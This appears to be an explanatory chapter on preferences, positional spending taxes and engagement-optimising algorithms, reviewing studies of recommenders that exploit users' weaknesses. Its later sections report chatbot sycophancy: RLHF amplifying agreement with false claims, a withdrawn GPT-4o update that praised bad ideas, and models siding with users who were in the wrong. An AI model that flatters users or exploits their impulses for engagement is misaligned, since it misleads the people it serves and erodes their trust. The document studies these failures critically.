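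A tax of 15, equal to the harm to the person left behind, is more precise because it lets through only the purchases that a machine counting every preference would approve. Someone who values being ahead at 15 won't buy, but someone who values it at 30 will, because 30 − 10 − 15 = +5, which is also the total when everyone's status counts. The 15 raised would compensate the loser. No official has to decide whether pride is a respectable motive, although someone still has to estimate the harm.

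Frank favours a progressive tax on consumption. Each household would report its income and savings and pay tax on the difference above an allowance, at rates that rise steeply for the biggest spenders. The tax assumes that spending is more positional than saving. Solnick and Hemenway's surveys give this assumption some support, since people seemed to compare themselves with others least over vacations, health and safety, the things they would tend to neglect in a race for bigger houses. But a broad tax would also fall on spending that nobody else sees.

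Andrew Kashdan and Daniel Klein objected in 2006 that rich people pay for innovation when they buy luxuries, as the first buyers of mobile phones did. Frank replied that the tax would shift money from consumption to investment, which also pays for new products and increases later consumption. The game can't settle this disagreement because its showpiece has no use except to be better than someone else's.

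Veblen goods are an unusually easy case. In 1987 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng pointed out that a tax on diamonds need not burden anybody if people want them only because they are expensive. The same holds for Ruth's watch to the extent that she wants it for its price. If half of the 900 were tax, her colleagues would still see that she had spent 900, and the 450 in tax could be spent on something useful.

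## What happens when systems optimise for what people choose

Most websites that recommend videos, posts or articles rank them by how likely each user is to click, watch or share. This treats engagement as revealed preference, so a video that Ruth watches to the end counts as one she wanted to watch. But people often watch things they later wish they hadn't, and an algorithm trained on what they watch will learn to recommend more things like them.

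### A recommender that knows its user's weaknesses

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that recommends one video a day to each user from 1,000 new ones. Five numbers describe what a video offers, such as its genre and storyline, and five more describe its tricks, such as cliff-hangers. Each user has ten matching numbers for her tastes and her weaknesses. If d_R is the distance between her tastes and what the video offers, and d_p the distance between her weaknesses and its tricks, then

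P(she watches to the end) = exp(−d_R² − d_p²),
benefit to her of watching = 10 − 100 × d_R².

Suppose the system can offer Ruth either of two videos. The benefit of whatever she would do instead counts as 0, so a video leaves her worse off if d_R² is above 0.1. Tricks make her more likely to watch but don't change how much she benefits.

| | d_R² | d_p² | Chance she watches | Benefit if she does |
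|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 0.05 | 0.60 | 52% | +5 |
| Cliff-hanger serial | 0.20 | 0.05 | 78% | −10 |

A system rewarded for completed videos will recommend the serial. In the simulation, which averaged results over 150 users, a system that had this goal and knew users' tastes and weaknesses got about 77% of its videos watched and left users at about −2.4 a day. A system that always picked the video closest to the user's tastes got 46% watched but left users at about +3.

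Some of these results follow from how Gorman and Armstrong set up the model. Their formula treats tastes and weaknesses alike, so knowing either is equally useful for getting a video watched. The loss of 2.4 also depends on the constant 10. At a watch rate of 77%, the two squared distances add up to about 0.26, and tastes should account for about half of that. Each completed video is then worth roughly 10 − 13 = −3 to the user, or −2.4 a day including the days when she watches nothing. If users had less worthwhile alternatives, so that the constant were 14, the same recommendations would leave them slightly better off. Above about 27, they would do better with the system that maximised viewing, because almost any video would be better than the alternative.

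The more general result is that a system rewarded for viewing will suit people's tastes less well if that lets it exploit their weaknesses more. Real users may lose more than the model implies, since it doesn't count manipulation itself as a harm. Gorman and Armstrong also cite a field experiment in which people clicked more because they couldn't find what they were looking for. An algorithm that maximised clicks would make that problem worse.

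### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Gorman and Armstrong's system has a goal that conflicts with its users' interests. But Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform can also harm users when its owners want only to make them happy. The owners see how long people stay, not how much they benefit, and may treat time spent as a measure of benefit.

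In their model, each item in a feed appeals to the user's impulsive self with probability p. When it does, she moves on to the next item without deciding anything. Otherwise her reflective self decides whether to stay. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self while its interest lasts, and after each item its interest continues with probability q. An item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. Once her interest has ended, she leaves as soon as an item fails to appeal to her impulsive self. On average,

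net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p),
items per session = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p).

The first term in each line comes from the part of the session she wanted, and the second from the part she didn't. Her reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and doesn't open it if the expected benefit is negative. W is 1 in the figures below.

| Change to the feed | p | q | v | Items per session | Net benefit |
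|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Harder to stop | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Harder still to stop | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Padded out | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

Three of these feeds produce sessions of five items, with benefits of 1, 10 and 2.5. A platform that sees only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed harder to leave, sessions get longer until p reaches 0.8, where the user gains nothing from her visits. Beyond that point she stops using the app. This may explain why some heavy users of social media suddenly delete their accounts.

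The padded feed harms users even when they don't act on impulse, for example by giving them a long series of instructional videos when a short one would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content that maximises engagement is worse for users than the best available content, it must either be harder to stop using or hold their interest for longer with less valuable items. They also prove that if nothing on a platform is very hard to stop using and all items are about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. They compare the first kind of platform to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps, and the second to a host who keeps refilling a bowl of salad.

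In the model, something is a benefit only if the reflective self values it. Someone who enjoys an hour of aimless scrolling and doesn't regret it could reasonably reject this form of preference purification.

### What users say about their feeds

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

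Participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely ratings vary). But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger (0.47) and more hostility to political opponents (0.24), and made readers feel worse about the other side (0.17). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm chose their tweets than when they saw the most recent ones.

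The comparison with recent tweets from the same accounts matters because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, by Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), also found that the algorithm amplified emotional and toxic tweets from accounts people followed, but those people may have wanted such tweets. Milli and colleagues asked users and showed that they often did not want them when the subject was politics. Still, the differences in ratings are small, and the overall result slightly favours the algorithm. Engagement ranking seems to serve users tolerably well on most subjects and worst on politics.

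In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of recommending news articles. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various articles and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train one algorithm to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones. In the main study of 6,488 people, some received a recommendation from one of these algorithms and others received a random article. The algorithm for ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the one for actual preferences was more likely to recommend a celebrity paternity scandal.

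The main comparison covered the 2,504 people for whom the two algorithms would have chosen different articles. The figures are average ratings out of 7, except in the first row.

| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
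| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People also said they would pay 19% more per month for the service based on ideal preferences. This is encouraging for companies, although nobody had to pay. After reading the worthier articles, people were also more satisfied with them in some ways, which counts against the idea that people merely claim to have better taste than they do.

But participants who declined a recommendation received a random article from a set of ten, so 60% of the people offered an article matched to their ideals preferred a random one. The experiment then made everyone read the recommended article, which a real website can't do. Each kind of recommendation did better on some measures. If welfare consists in enjoyment, the article about the celebrity scandal was the better choice. It was worse only if people's own judgement of whether they are better off counts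 for more than enjoyment.

### Sycophancy in chatbots

A chatbot can make a similar mistake by telling people what they like to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning unwarranted agreement or flattery. Users often reward this bias, unlike the order effects in shopping agents.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a slight preference for agreement among the people who rate answers can become a strong habit in the model. Suppose a user makes a false claim and the untrained model has two possible answers. It agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, a reward function fitted with the Boltzmann formula will score it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

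odds after training = odds before × exp(k × 0.41),

where k measures how strongly training favours high-scoring answers over staying close to the original model. The model agrees 39% of the time when k is 1, 76% when it is 5 and 96% when it is 10. Generating four answers and keeping the one with the highest score would also raise the rate to 76%, with no further training. The raters were divided 60 to 40, but the finished model hardly ever corrects the user.

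With more than two possible answers, average scores may not determine whether training increases agreement. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase it even if answers that correct a false claim score higher on average. But a model that almost never agreed with a false claim before training has little agreement to amplify. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward functions often favoured agreement, and that this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

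OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it. Users had posted examples of the model praising bad ideas. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Trials before the release had suggested that users liked the new version, so the trials that should have revealed the problem were affected by it too.

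People may prefer flattery even when it affects how they treat others. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did. On posts selected from a Reddit forum because the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. This selection probably exaggerates the contrast with people.

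Their two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, provide better evidence. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves as more in the right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point. In the other, people read an answer to somebody else's dilemma, and both effects were larger. In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9% higher, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

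A developer who trained a model on these participants' ratings would therefore make it more sycophantic. But the experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised, and some people in the first experiment may have been in the right. Wanting reassurance is also not necessarily irrational. If Ruth asks a chatbot whether her watch was a silly purchase and hopes only to feel better, a kind answer gives her what she wants. If she wants an honest opinion and mistakes flattery for one, the chatbot has failed her, but she may give it a thumbs-up in either case.

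### Optimising for reflective judgements

A natural remedy is to optimise for what people endorse on reflection instead of what they click on, but this takes more than asking them for a judgement. A thumbs-up is a judgement too, and optimising for it can still produce sycophancy. People usually give it right after reading an answer, before they have seen the results of the advice. A useful rating would have to come later or from someone better informed. Cheng and colleagues' participants might have rated the flattering chatbot lower a month later if the quarrel had continued, but the experiment didn't follow them that long.

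Sometimes developers can correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level before training. In the example above, subtracting 0.41 from the score of the agreeing answer would leave the model agreeing 30% of the time, as it did before training. The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy that was already there, and it requires someone to know which of the user's claims are false. That is feasible for arithmetic but much harder for a quarrel between friends.

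People asked what they would ideally read may describe the person they would like to be, or give the answer they think the researcher wants, which is why economists have usually trusted choices more than statements. Reflection also doesn't remove every objectionable preference. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But this was mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking less hostile tweets higher when users wanted them equally greatly reduced that hostility without giving people more tweets from their own side, but it added a goal of the designer's to what users asked for.

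Another problem is that platforms record every click but get relatively few survey answers. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using those answers to find out what kind of content a platform has, rather than to rank each item. If reported satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop using. Suggesting breaks can also help, because people who are still interested will carry on, while those who have merely failed to stop will tend to leave. Platforms can also predict survey answers from behaviour. Milli and her co-authors describe a workshop where specialists from seven major platforms agreed that using such surveys in ranking can make users more likely to stay with a platform. Companies that sell advertising would therefore not always lose money by following users' stated preferences, though they might if people spent less time on the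 site.

Whether the remedy is paternalistic depends partly on who sets the ideal. With ordinary nudges, an official or a company decides what is good for everybody. Khambatta and colleagues argue that their approach is better because the algorithm learns each person's own ideals. This answers the objection that designers impose their own values, but not the objection that they favour one of a person's conflicting preferences over another. Someone who says she ideally wants to read about pensions may still resent a website that hides the celebrity news. They also propose letting users choose how often they see each kind of content, which would be less paternalistic if users could change the settings whenever they liked. But a tired user could then switch back to celebrity news, so the settings would protect her ideals only until she changed them.

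### Should machines know about human biases?

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for a machine to know people's irrationalities than their values, however powerful the machine is. They therefore advise designers to have the machine learn values directly, rather than learn biases first and then work out values from behaviour. Their advice seems to conflict with Chan, Critch and Dragan's finding that a machine with a good model of people's biases can infer their preferences more accurately.

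The two findings concern machines with different goals. Most of Gorman and Armstrong's systems earn reward when a viewer finishes a video, so anything they learn about her helps them get her to finish, whether or not that is good for her. Chan, Critch and Dragan's machine only has to infer what a person wants, so it gains nothing by exploiting her. Kleinberg and his co-authors likewise assume a platform that wants its users to benefit, so they recommend modelling the conflict between the impulsive and reflective selves.

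Gorman and Armstrong's results suggest that a system's goal matters more than the information it has about users. The system that left users at −2.4 and the one that left them at +3 both had full information about their tastes, and the second did better because it used that information for a different purpose. Information about users' weaknesses could even have helped the second system, for example when choosing between two videos that would both benefit a user.

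| | d_R² | d_p² | Chance she watches | Benefit if she does | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to her tastes | 0.03 | 0.80 | 44% | +7 | +3.1 |
| Nearly as close, with a cliff-hanger | 0.04 | 0.30 | 71% | +6 | +4.3 |

A system that considers only a viewer's tastes picks the first video, while one that also accounts for her weakness for cliff-hangers can pick the second and do her more good on average. Some people would object to a machine manipulating them, even for their own benefit, but the machine could avoid this by asking for permission.

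Withholding information about users' weaknesses from a system may not protect them for long. In the simulation, the system that started with information only about users' tastes did the least harm at first, but it gradually learned their weaknesses from which videos they finished, and its results moved towards those of the system that had full information from the start. Data on what people want and what they do provides much of the information a system needs to infer their mistakes.

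The advice makes more sense when nobody can be sure of a machine's goal. Gorman and Armstrong are partly concerned with systems still in development, whose designers are still correcting their objectives. A commercial assistant's goal can also change after release. An assistant that knows Ruth tends to spend her savings around the tenth of the month can offer her a locked account on the first. If a company that takes commission from shops later buys the assistant, it can use the same knowledge to choose when to show Ruth watches to buy. A designer who can't rule this out has a good reason to store as little as possible about Ruth's weaknesses, or to keep that information where only she can release it.

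Ignorance of human irrationality can also cause problems. Gorman and Armstrong acknowledge at the start of their paper that a system trained on behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and optimise for them. A recommender that cannot represent Ruth's weakness for cliff-hangers will keep recommending the serial, even if its designer wants to give her what she likes.
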